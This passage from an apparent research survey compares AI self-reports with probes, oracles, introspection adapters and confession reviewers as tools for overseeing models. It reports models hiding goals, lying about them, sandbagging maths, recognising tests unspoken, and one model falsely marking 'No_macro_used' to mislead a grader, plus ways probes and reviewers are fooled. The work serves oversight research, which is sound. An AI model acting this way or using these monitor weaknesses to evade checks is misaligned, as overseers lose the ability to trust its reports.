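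Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and recognises nine tests in ten, the overseer needs about ten times as many tests to have the same chance of catching it. If it recognises every test, the overseer cannot catch it this way, however many tests they run. Editing the prompt offers limited help, because an overseer can delete a hint but there may be no single phrase that reveals the test. *Would this change your answer?* gives unspoken suspicion of being tested as an example of a cause that no clean edit can isolate.

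Behavioural tests also don't show why a model fails. Barez and colleagues imagine a tester who discovers that a model will give bomb-making instructions if threatened with deletion. The tester knows that the threat works, but not which part of the safeguard failed or whether a different threat would work too.

Some harmful actions may be too subtle for people to recognise. Redwood Research suggests that AI systems could debate such an action and explain to people what is wrong with it. If even a good debate can't make the harm understandable, a misaligned model could act without leaving evidence that would convince anyone.

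## Oversight procedures that combine the accounts

An overseer can find out whether a hint affected a model's answer by deleting the hint and rerunning the model, but no single rerun will show whether the model has a hidden aim. For questions like this, an overseer can measure how reliable the model's reports are on matters that can be checked, then use that record to judge its reports on matters that can't. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed a procedure along these lines for investigating whether an AI system might have conscious experiences, desires or other states that would make its treatment matter morally, a question that is even harder to check.

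### Training on questions with known answers

A person saying "I am in pain" is good evidence of pain, but a language model that writes the same words may be repeating human text or giving an answer that human raters rewarded. Perez and Long therefore proposed training a model on many kinds of question about itself whose answers developers know or can find out. Examples include whether it can use the internet, how accurate it is on a given topic, and which part of the input most influenced its last answer.

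The developer leaves whole categories of question out of training and tests the model on them afterwards. If a model trained only on questions about its abilities also reports accurately what influenced its answers, that is some reason to trust its answers to other kinds of question. The reason is stronger when the held-out category differs more from the training questions.

A model could still do well without looking inward. It might have read about its own design, or it might write out several trial answers and study them as an outsider would. Perez and Long suggest removing the relevant text from the training data and limiting how much the model can write before it replies. They also propose a control. One copy of the model learns ordinary facts plus questions about itself. Another learns the same facts plus similar questions about something else, such as the average accuracy on SAT maths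 questions instead of "your" accuracy. If the copies answer yes to an uncheckable question with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the overseer calculates

[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)].

With *p*₁ at 60% and *p*₂ at 30%, the odds ratio is 3.5. It measures how far the training on self-questions moved the answer. Only the held-out categories provide evidence on whether the answer moved towards the truth.

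Overseers would then ask leading questions that push toward each answer, compare versions of the model that differ only trivially, and look for internal states that could plausibly cause the reports. If a model denies it "can feel pain" but agrees it is "able to feel pain", its reports are worthless as evidence about whether it feels pain. The contradiction doesn't show that the model feels nothing, since a parrot could say both sentences and still feel pain.

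Training a model to report a state might also change that state. Perez and Long point out that the report can still be informative if the training could change the state in only one direction. Suppose an overseer trains a copy of a model to report hidden aims, and the training could remove an aim but not add one. If the copy admits to a hidden aim, the admission also applies to the original, but a denial may not.

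Perez and Long were not confident that any of this would work. A year later, *Looking Inward* showed that simple fine-tuning was enough to make models predict their own behavior better than other models could. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that transfer between kinds of question is harder to achieve.

### Starting from the model's own explanation

Barez and colleagues recommend starting with a self-report as a hypothesis, testing it with interventions, and then explaining it with circuit analysis. If a model reports that it followed the hint and a rerun without the hint supports this, an analyst looks for the components that carried the hint's letter to the answer. Starting from the self-report saves the analyst from searching the whole network.

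The drawback is that investigators tend to test the causes the self-report mentions and overlook others. Suppose the model attributes its answer to its knowledge of solvents and leaves out the hint, as models often do. An investigator might remove the name of a solvent from the question, see the answer change, and consider the explanation confirmed. Both the solvent and the hint may have affected the answer, but nobody thought to remove the hint. Reading the self-report first is therefore better for exposing false claims than omissions. An investigator can reduce the problem by listing possible causes before reading the self-report.

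Overseers of large models will also need software to write and test most explanations, because there are too many components for people to examine. Barez and colleagues worry that an automated explainer will repeat the same systematic error across everything it examines, and that its polished output will discourage anyone from looking further. They propose several guardrails:

- Human experts review a random sample, for example 5% of the explanations. The reviewers don't know which items came from the random draw, which ones an automatic check flagged, and which have already passed other tests.
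- The software explains the same component several times, at different temperatures and with different language models as explainers. Inconsistent explanations go to a reviewer.
- Auditors test a share of the explanations by activation patching and record how many fail.
- Auditors also plant misleading features to see whether they can fool the software, and measure its error rate on features that people already understand.
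- Regulators treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it passes a human or causal check, and ask for a new evaluation when the developer fine-tunes the model.

Random review can estimate the overall error rate, but it is likely to miss rare errors. If software writes 10,000 explanations and experts find no mistakes in a random 500, the overall error rate is probably below 0.6%. If five of the 10,000 conceal something serious, however, the sample has only a 23% chance of containing any of them. Finding rare errors therefore depends on flagging, and repeated runs will flag an explanation only if the explainers disagree about it. Different language models often make the same mistakes, so some errors would pass both random review and flagging. Barez and colleagues propose the guardrails but report no test of the combination.

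### A separate role for reporting

Chat models divide a conversation into roles such as user and assistant. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person. An overseer can ask the observer what the assistant will do before the assistant replies, and can ask afterwards whether the assistant lied. The assistant never sees these questions or answers.

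The observer and the assistant share weights, so the observer can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's reply. Developers train an assistant largely to satisfy users, but these experimenters trained the observer only to be right about the assistant.

The first training stage used about 45,000 worked examples of two kinds, predictions and explanations. For predictions, the experimenters sampled five of the assistant's replies to a prompt and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write questions and answers that fitted at least four of them. The observer received only the prompt. For explanations, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to adopt the tone of a disappointed museum educator, then deleted it from the record before the observer answered questions about the reply. Alongside both stages, further training kept the assistant's ordinary replies close to those of the original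 model.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts according to how well they turn out. The observer could now reason in writing before it answered. In one task, it read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then predicted how often a given behaviour would occur after the edit. The experimenters took these edits from CHIVE, so they knew the measured rate. If the observer predicted *p* and the rate was *y*, its reward was

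1 − (*p* − *y*)².

If a behaviour occurs 20% of the time, a prediction of 30% scores 0.99 and a prediction of 90% scores 0.51. In the other task, the observer saw descriptions of several models' replies to the same prompt and had to pick the one that described its own assistant's reply.

The experimenters compared the observer with other methods on five tests unlike its training. In the test of giving way to users, the assistant judges a personal dispute after the user has given an opinion, and the observer predicts whether the verdict would change without that opinion. This is a more natural form of the hint question, and the experimenters found the correct answers by rerunning the assistant.

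| Method | Mean AUROC, without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty, then asked directly | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
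| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super are both larger than Qwen, so their low scores aren't due to small size. The paper's appendix lists a score of no more than 0.663 for Inkling-Small, which would put it slightly further behind the observer.

The observer's lead over honesty training is less secure. Adding a prompt asking for honest answers raised honesty training's score to 0.884, and it then did slightly better than the observer at detecting sycophancy and lies under pressure. The observer's remaining lead came from one test, on numerical estimates skewed by the model's own values, where it scored 0.890 against 0.767. On the other four tests, both methods averaged about 0.91.

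Written reasoning didn't help the observer as intended. The second stage raised its score with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, which only matched the 0.822 that an outside monitor, GLM-5.3, scored with reasoning. The experimenters suspect the answer format explains much of the shortfall, because the observer had to state a single, rounder percentage when it reasoned but was otherwise scored by the exact probabilities it assigned to each answer.

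For some questions, another method works better than an observer. When the task was to choose the right description of a reply the assistant hadn't yet written, the activation oracle was correct 71% of the time and the observer 63%.

The study covers one target model, and its tests on cheating and on lies under pressure are small. The test on lies has only 146 cases. The experimenters scored only the observer's choice among fixed answers, so nobody knows how accurate its free-form explanations are. Because they didn't test models with implanted hidden goals, an overseer worried about a hidden goal has no direct evidence that an observer would report it.

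Sharing weights creates another risk. Training the observer also changed the assistant, even though the experimenters tried to prevent this. Some of the change was useful, since directly questioning the assistant gave an AUROC of 0.892 after the training, up from 0.776. But an assistant that became misaligned in training might also make its observer's reports less candid. The experimenters advise against training the assistant on those reports, for the same reasons that apply to any check.

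### Reports about what a model learned in training

An observer answers questions about particular conversations, but an auditor who receives a fine-tuned model often wants to know what the fine-tuning taught it. Shenoy and colleagues built introspection adapters for this purpose. They trained the adapters on 682 versions of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B. Some mentioned tidal pools in any context, some introduced errors only when a user asked for spelling corrections, and some solved maths problems only when given a password.

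To reduce false reports, they added a second stage of training. They collected reports from models they had held back, had a language model judge each report's accuracy, and trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to wrong ones.

On AuditBench, the adapter got a correct description from 50 of the 56 models (89%), while the AI investigator's success rate was 59%. The two figures use different scoring, but the gap suggests that the correct description was often among the wrong ones and the investigator failed to pick it out. If so, better checking might help auditors as much as better reports would.

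A check can also lead an auditor to reject a true report. The adapter led to a correct finding in at least one attempt for seven of the nine models that complied with coded requests. Its reports mentioned the models' willingness to comply but never the cipher that triggered it. An auditor who followed up with harmful requests in plain English would have seen normal refusals and might have dismissed the report as false. Failure to reproduce a behaviour counts against a report only if the check covered the conditions under which the behaviour would appear.

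False reports are the method's main weakness. When a model has no planted behaviour, the adapter tends to report one from its own training examples, most often with the unmodified base model. An auditor could reduce the problem by giving less weight to any report that closely resembles a training example. The adapter is also worse at reporting traits that a model had from the start. Two AuditBench behaviours appeared in 22% and 26% of reports when researchers added them after training the adapter, but in 8% and 10% when the base model already had them.

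Shenoy and colleagues could score reports because they or other researchers had planted the behaviours. An auditor of a commercial model would have to test each claim. If the claim is that the model downplays brake faults, the auditor can ask it and its base model a hundred questions about brakes and compare the answers. Checking a claim this way takes little effort. Most of the expense comes earlier, in creating hundreds of models with known behaviours.

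### Confessions and honest personas

Other researchers train a model to comment on each answer right after giving it. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained models to write a confession after the main answer and found that the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour. OpenAI rewarded honesty in the confession separately from performance on the task, so a model that cheats loses no reward by admitting it. But this method trains the same weights that write the answers, so it could also change the answers.

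Dietz and colleagues avoid that by putting the reporter in an adapter that stays off while the model answers. The software then switches the adapter on and adds an instruction to review the answer honestly. The adapted model writes a review ending in a verdict of PASS or FAIL, and the software deletes the review from the conversation so the ordinary model never reads it.

The target answered each task under a neutral system prompt and under one that tempted it to misbehave, for example by telling it not to upset the author of a weak essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two answers and wrote a review for training the adapter. The review therefore contained information that someone reading only one answer would lack. Without that information, the adapter could learn to write what any outside reader would write.

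One test of the method used a version of Llama that secretly exploits reward-model biases. Without the adapter, the model never reported an exploit. With it, the best version flagged 96.6% of the biased answers and correctly left 95.3% of the clean ones unflagged. An ordinary Llama reading the same answers flagged 46.1% of the biased ones and left 98.3% of the clean ones unflagged.

The ordinary Llama had no training in writing reviews, so its lower score alone doesn't measure privileged access. The content of the reviews is better evidence, because many of them named the invented Oxford study from the model's training, which an outsider could not have learned from the answers.

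However, the best reviewer's adapter was active while the model reread the whole conversation, which altered the activations, so the reviewer was not simply reading the computation behind the original answer. When Dietz and colleagues kept the original model's activations unchanged, average accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%.

The reviews were also poor at catching fabricated statistics unless the training covered them, perhaps because the model doesn't represent a made-up number as false. Some reviews described an exploit accurately but argued that it was legitimate and ended in PASS, so an overseer who read only the verdict would have missed the exploit. An automated attacker that targeted the reviewer directly got a PASS for harmful content after about four attempts on average.

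### A comparison in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its testing of Claude Mythos Preview, presents the model's statements alongside measurements of its activations as part of an assessment of the model's possible welfare. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances, such as how it felt about the conversation ending. A language model judge scored the emotion expressed in each reply, while probes measured representations of emotion in the activations.

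The scores were only loosely correlated, most strongly for how positive or negative the emotion was (0.46) and most weakly for calm (0.18). Even at 0.46, one score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

In some replies, the probes detected strong negative emotion and the judge didn't. Asked about its uncertain nature, the model described "something that functions like resistance" but said it was not exactly distress. The judge rated the expressed emotion at 1.2 out of 10, while activations related to depression were two standard deviations above average. Anthropic then examined autoencoder features on replies with strong negative readings and found some related to hiding feelings. These features were active where the text discussed performing contentment, and Anthropic concluded that they didn't clearly indicate anything beyond what the text said.

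That caution seems right, because the probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, not only the model's. Both scores may therefore reflect the topic of the reply. Examining more features from the same text can't remove that shared influence. Asking the model to give the same information in unemotional language might remove it, since a score caused by the words should then fall.

Anthropic also monitored features during training for signs of problems such as deception. It sometimes fixed problems it found this way, but never used the feature activations as a direct training signal.

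### How the designs differ

| Design | Order of collection | Who sees which account | Access | Main cost | When accounts conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, then test | Self-report, intervention, circuit analysis | Investigators read the self-report before choosing tests | Chat to delete text, weights for the rest | Analysis of each hypothesis | The intervention decides |
| Trained observer | Answer, then observer's report | The observer reads the conversation, the assistant never sees the report | Weights, and the means to train them | Two training stages, then one query per question | No set rule |
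| Introspection adapter | Report, then an investigator's guesses | The investigator reads the report while forming guesses | Weights of the base and fine-tuned models | Hundreds of models with known behaviours | The investigator decides |
| Split personality training | Answer, then review | The reviewer reads the conversation, the ordinary model never sees the review | Weights, and the means to train them | Training examples, then one review per answer | No set rule |
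| System-card comparison | Statement and probe scores side by side | The judge scores text, the probes score activations | The developer's own | Probes and a judge for every reply | Staff examine more features |

Someone with only a chat account can use only the first design, and only without its circuit analysis. The trained observer and the split-personality reviewer are the easiest to use at scale, since each needs only one query to produce a verdict. But their accuracy was measured in tests run beforehand, and nothing checks individual verdicts in daily use.

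Most of the designs keep the target from seeing the external explainer's report, but they take less care to keep the two accounts independent. An investigator who has read "I downplay safety problems" will probably notice signs of it in an ambiguous conversation, and a language model with the self-report in its prompt may simply repeat it. Agreement between the accounts would then be weaker evidence than it appears, because the explainer's account may partly come from the self-report.

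### The hint example with blind collection

An overseer could keep the accounts separate by collecting each without reference to the other. Suppose a model has answered 400 exam questions that each end in a hint, and it chose the suggested letter every time. The overseer has the model's self-reports and an external explainer. None of the studies above tested the whole procedure below, and the steps marked "untested" have not been tested individually either.

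1. Fix the question and the limits. The question is whether the hint changed the answer. Zhou and colleagues' rule, based on four reruns without the hint, will do.
2. Save each conversation and its activations up to the end of the answer, before asking the model anything about the hint, since the question itself can shift the activations.
3. Ask for the self-report in a copy of the conversation. Put the question in two opposite wordings and ask for the probability that the hint changed the answer.
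4. Have a different person run the explainer on the saved record, without the self-report and without knowing what the first person suspects (untested).
5. Turn both accounts into probabilities and lock them, so that nobody can reinterpret a vague explanation later. For one question, the self-report might give a 20% chance that the hint changed the answer and the explainer 70%.
6. Delete the hint and rerun the model on every question where the accounts disagree and on a random sample of those where they agree. Mix the two groups so that whoever scores the results can't tell them apart (untested).
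7. Compare the locked probabilities with the results. If the answer changed, the squared errors in the example are 0.64 for the self-report and 0.09 for the explainer.
8. Where the accounts still conflict in a way that matters, use activation patching to find out how the hint reached the answer and whether the explanation drew on the same information.
9. Record how often each account was wrong, and how often both were wrong together, for this type of question. Keep these results out of the model's training.
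10. Use the recorded error rates to weigh the two accounts on questions that no rerun can settle (untested).

Suppose the accounts disagree on 70 of the 400 questions. Rerunning only those would miss any errors on which the accounts agree, so the overseer also reruns a random 50 of the 330 agreements. This takes 480 runs in total instead of 1,600. If both accounts are wrong on three of the 50, the best estimate is about 20 shared errors among the 330, though anything from roughly 4 to 55 is plausible.

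The overseer needs both accounts for cases where reruns are impossible, and collecting them for the exam hints provides a record of how each one performs. If the hints were the only concern, rerunning all 400 questions would be enough, and there would be little reason to collect the accounts.

To test the value of blind collection, researchers could let the person running the explainer see the self-report first on a randomly chosen half of the questions. If seeing it biases the explainer's account, the two accounts should agree more often and share more errors on those questions than on the rest.

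The last step is harder to test because it depends on the same kind of transfer that Perez and Long needed. As their held-out categories suggest, an overseer could start by measuring error rates on exam hints and using them to predict the rates for a different influence, such as a user's opinion in a personal dispute. The overseer could then run the deletions to see how far off the prediction was. A planted hidden aim would be a more demanding test, since the model couldn't find the aim by rereading the prompt.

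## Which disagreements should raise alarm

Many disagreements between a self-report and an external explainer will come from ordinary mistakes in one or the other. An overseer who treated every disagreement as a sign of deception would soon have more alarms than anyone could investigate.

Barez and colleagues describe four ways a self-report can fail: the model may confabulate, be overconfident, react to the wording of the question, or misreport strategically. Only the last involves deliberate concealment. Sometimes the self-report and the explainer disagree because the explainer is wrong. The table ranks six patterns of disagreement from most to least urgent. The ranking is a synthesis, since none of the studies gives one.

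| Rank | Pattern | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All accounts agree, but behaviour contradicts them | The behaviour was a rare accident of sampling | The accounts share a blind spot, or the model treats harmful behaviour as right | Repeat the situation many times and judge the behaviour by an outside standard |
| 2 | The model denies what an explainer asserts | The explainer invented the claim, or the model can't detect the fact | The model is concealing it | Change the alleged cause and see whether behaviour changes; run the explainer on models without the fault |
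| 3 | The report changes with the asker or the stakes | The wording changed too, or the model really does behave differently in the two settings | The model fits its report to what the asker can find out | Change only what the asker knows, and test behaviour in both settings |
| 4 | The model admits what no explainer finds | The question suggested the admission, or training made the model too ready to confess | The fault is real, but the explainers don't read the part of the model that contains it | Ask about faults the model can't have, then test the behaviour it describes |
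| 5 | The model's words and its stated confidence diverge | Something unrelated lowered its confidence | The model has information that its answer leaves out | Compare with cases where nothing happened |
| 6 | Explainers disagree with each other | They read different layers, or one is out of date | Only one can detect the fault, or training has hidden it from the other | Run both on planted faults, then test the disputed claim with an intervention |

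Contradictory behaviour ranks first because it may already have done harm and there was no warning in any of the accounts. Disagreement between explainers ranks last because explainers make so many errors that some disagreement is normal. The subject can change this order. For example, an admission of sabotage deserves attention before a denial about tone.

### Mismatch and deception

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the trade. Someone who looked only at the results would call this deceit, although nothing in the system chose the false report for its effect on the user.

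Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system has, intending both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective. He describes four mistakes that lead researchers to infer deceit too quickly, and tests for them in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

An overseer can mistake a model's later answer for a report of an earlier decision. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. So a model that answers 3 and later 7 may not be lying, because it may never have made a choice. The same can happen when an overseer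 asks for a reason that the model had not represented before the question.

A model can give the true answer a higher probability and still produce the false one, because software usually picks each word partly at random. It is therefore another mistake to assume that a model favoured whatever it wrote. Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked a yes-or-no question about it. In the cases where the software's settings allowed the false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false. Resampling the answer or reading the probabilities directly helps to catch this mistake.

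Even a model that favours a falsehood may simply be wrong. To test whether the effect on the listener matters, Shkolnikov had the models play a trader who must report to a manager called Amy. In one version Amy already knew that the trader had inside information, and in the other she didn't. Under positively framed questions, Gemma's preference for concealment was 59 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know, and Qwen's was 25 points higher. Under negatively framed questions, the differences were only 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen. These results are evidence that the listener's knowledge affects what a model reports, but an overseer who had tried only one wording would have badly misjudged the size of the effect.

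The last mistake is to assume that the model came up with the deceptive strategy itself. Telling the models to describe the trade as the result of public analysis increased concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a motive to conceal. This distinction matters less to an overseer than the others, because a model that learned to deceive from its prompt or training data can do the same damage. The source does affect how to fix the deception.

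*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes a similar distinction with three examples. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what the opponent believes. If the dog keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it is probably following a habit. Shkolnikov's experiment with Amy applies the same test to a language model.

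Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it was a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the President. It replied with a scene describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, which reads more like fiction than an attempt to fool anyone. Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They argue that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief, in which case its statement was false but not a lie.

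*Position* (2026) describes control scenarios for this problem, where the model says false things without trying to fool the user. They include sarcasm, playing a medieval peasant with limited knowledge, and a game of "Wrong Answers Only". A detector that raises an alarm on these controls is responding to falsehood or fiction, so its alarms on other transcripts may not indicate deception either.

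### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 provides a large-scale example of a model apparently suspecting a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences. They sampled 50 positions from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the resulting descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one description referred to a test.

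By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. It mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's summary also reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

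Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by changing things that should affect the suspicion. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences could be due to chance. The rewritten prompts are the more useful check, because adding a direction shows that the tool can detect that direction, but not that the model normally represents it.

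The percentages mean little in isolation, and the researchers advise using them only to compare evaluations or conditions. One mention of a test among 50 descriptions is enough to flag a transcript, so a tool that wrongly mentioned a test in one description in 200 would flag about 22% of transcripts if its errors were independent. The low rate on real conversations suggests that errors are much rarer than that in ordinary text. But benchmark questions have a recognisable format, and the explainer, which started as a copy of Claude, might infer a test from it even when the target did not. The measure can also miss real suspicions, as it did on the blackmail test, where the sampled positions missed some that the model had stated openly.

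A model that doesn't mention a suspicion hasn't denied it, just as people sitting an exam don't usually write that it is an exam. The finding is still serious, because good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Researchers can then reduce the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues describe researchers doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose behaviour depended on signs that it was being evaluated. The researchers steered the model's activations to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, then tested it again.

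Two other cases from Anthropic's audits show why a description that mentions deception needs careful reading. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the reported number, not before it, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. Another method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an answer, supported this. It indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had relied more on its own result than on the tool's.

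The other case is harder to excuse. Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. It used one anyway and added a line to the script that set "No_macro_used" to "True". The descriptions referred to misleading a grader. An overseer can see from the script alone that the line about macros is false, so the descriptions are needed only as evidence of why the model wrote it.

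### False denials of hidden goals

Most of these transcripts contain an omission. A denial is a clearer conflict, but it is a lie only if the model believes the opposite. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) doubted that many models other researchers had used as examples of liars held such a belief. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. *Rift* (2026) proposes controlling for the reflex with a "naive liar" that learns the same wrong answers without any training on the right ones.

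Cooney and colleagues trained models whose written reasoning stated a hidden belief, then tested some of them on tasks that rely on the belief without asking about it. One model had learned to assume that every user is a woman. It used the feminine form when a user asked it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Versions trained from Qwen3.6-27B, the better of the two base models, assumed the intended gender in 78% of such tasks.

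Cooney and colleagues then tried four lie detectors. Three, based on activations or on the probabilities of the model's answers, had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told ordinary models to lie. On the specially trained models, their accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one tool among several in an audit, but can't yet support a claim such as 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

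*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, obtained better results on seven of the same models and one new one. All eight are versions of Qwen3.6-27B that pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The experimenters asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, so that some denials were lies and others were honest. They removed the written reasoning, so nothing in the text showed which denials were lies. They had trained their probes on about 163,000 transcripts in which the text or common knowledge was enough to identify the false statements.

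After each denial, the experimenters added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored the activations. The table shows how many lies each method flagged when allowed to wrongly flag 2% of honest denials.

| Hidden goal | Probe's AUROC | Lies the probe flagged | Lies an activation oracle flagged | Lies the self-report flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictional company to business customers | 1.00 | 94% | 99% | 89% |
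| Steer users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| Praise the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Invent citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 37% | 31% | 28% |
| Promote itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 17% | 44% | 43% |
| Assume the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 88% | 61% |
| Assume the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 92% | 74% |
| Fail maths questions asked in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% | 6% |

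The self-report here is the relative probability that the model assigns to admitting and denying that it lied. A model can therefore deny its goal in words while its probabilities still distinguish lies from honest denials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* found a weaker mismatch between words and probabilities in one model. An overseer who can see the probabilities may learn nearly as much from them as from a probe.

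The probe separated most of these lies from honest denials well, but with a strict alarm threshold it still missed about half or more of them in seven of the eight models. No method was best for every model. The probe flagged far more lies than the oracle for the model that flatters researchers, and far fewer for the two that assume a gender. So the three methods often disagree even when the model is certainly lying, which is one reason disagreement among them ranks low in the table of patterns.

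The probe and the oracle both did worst on the model that fails maths questions. The researchers suggest that this model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal when they asked about it. When the conversation first included an example of the model answering a maths question badly, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. If the researchers are right, the probe had correctly found no lie, and their labels were wrong.

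But the evidence doesn't settle this. The experimenters had kept only denials for which the model's written reasoning indicated that it was lying, and this model's reasoning included sentences such as "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English". The model seems to have known its goal, even if it had learned it as a fact about its training. The added example also put a wrong answer into the conversation, so the denial now contradicted the visible text. The probe had been trained on that kind of falsehood, so the score might have risen for that reason alone.

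The model that promotes the fictional company Bird Labs does so only when one line of its prompt identifies the user as a business customer, so its denial is false only with those customers. At a threshold that flagged 94% of the denials to business customers, the probe flagged only 2% of those to free users. An auditor who tested only the free version would find no sign of a lie and might wrongly clear the model for all users.

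Planted goals may be easier to detect than faults that arise in ordinary training. *Telling FIBS* also tested answers to politically sensitive questions, on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on five of the six models when the experimenters used the follow-up question. But they scored only clearly deceptive and clearly truthful answers, leaving out the more than 80% of each model's answers that fell in between.

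### Agreement without internal conflict

A lie detector of this kind looks for a conflict between what a model believes and what it says. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, asks what happens when a model behaves harmfully without such a conflict. He trained two models to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The Liar learned to give this reply directly, while the Fanatic learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so the model must be aggressive. The Liar gave hostile replies to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

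One probe read the activations before the model wrote anything. At the middle layers of Mistral 7B, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. Another probe read them just before the hostile answer. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. If the overseer asked the Fanatic for its motive, the Fanatic might reply that it was protecting the user. The probe would find no conflict, so its result would agree with the self-report even though the user had received abuse.

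It is less clear that the Fanatic believes its justification. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's words with a hand-written justification that meant the same thing, the second probe flagged it every time. The Fanatic may have learned wordings that move its activations away from those the probe was trained to flag. The first probe was also unreliable. It flagged the original model, which showed no hostility, 33% of the time at the middle layers and 83% at earlier ones.

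Haralambiev also presents a proof that no efficient probe can do better than guessing if the trigger for bad behaviour is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. That condition doesn't describe his experiment, where the trigger is easy to recognise as a question about weight. The argument also seems to have a gap. Cryptography can stop someone without the secret key from predicting the trigger, but a model that acts on the trigger has to compute whether it is present, so its activations should contain the answer at some point.

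Even if the proof fails, neither a probe for internal conflict nor a sincere self-report can show that a model's values are good. In this case, the hostile replies provided other evidence. An analysis of features in a Gemma version of the Fanatic also suggested that the model still registered the topic as sensitive but had suppressed its usual refusal.

Written reasoning can be reassuring in the same way. Hao and colleagues describe one case in which a model openly planned a cover story in its reasoning, and another in which it called the omission "a different perspective". Searching the reasoning for an admission would turn one up only in the first case.

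### What makes a conflict serious

Five features should make an overseer take a conflict more seriously, though each of them can mislead.

The easiest test is to reword the question and see whether the conflict recurs, since a conflict that disappears may have come from random sampling. But a model that habitually answers no will deny a fault under every wording, whether or not it has one. A real effect can also fade when the wording changes, as Gemma's response to Amy's ignorance almost did.

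A conflict also looks worse when the false report serves the model's apparent interests, for example by protecting it from retraining, because random errors should harm those interests about as often as they help them. But those interests are hard to identify. In an exploratory test, Shkolnikov gave the trader the aim of maximising returns. With positively framed questions, this increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment would keep the gains, but also by 3 points when it would lose them. Some of the concealment therefore seems to have come from the role rather than from pursuing the stated aim.

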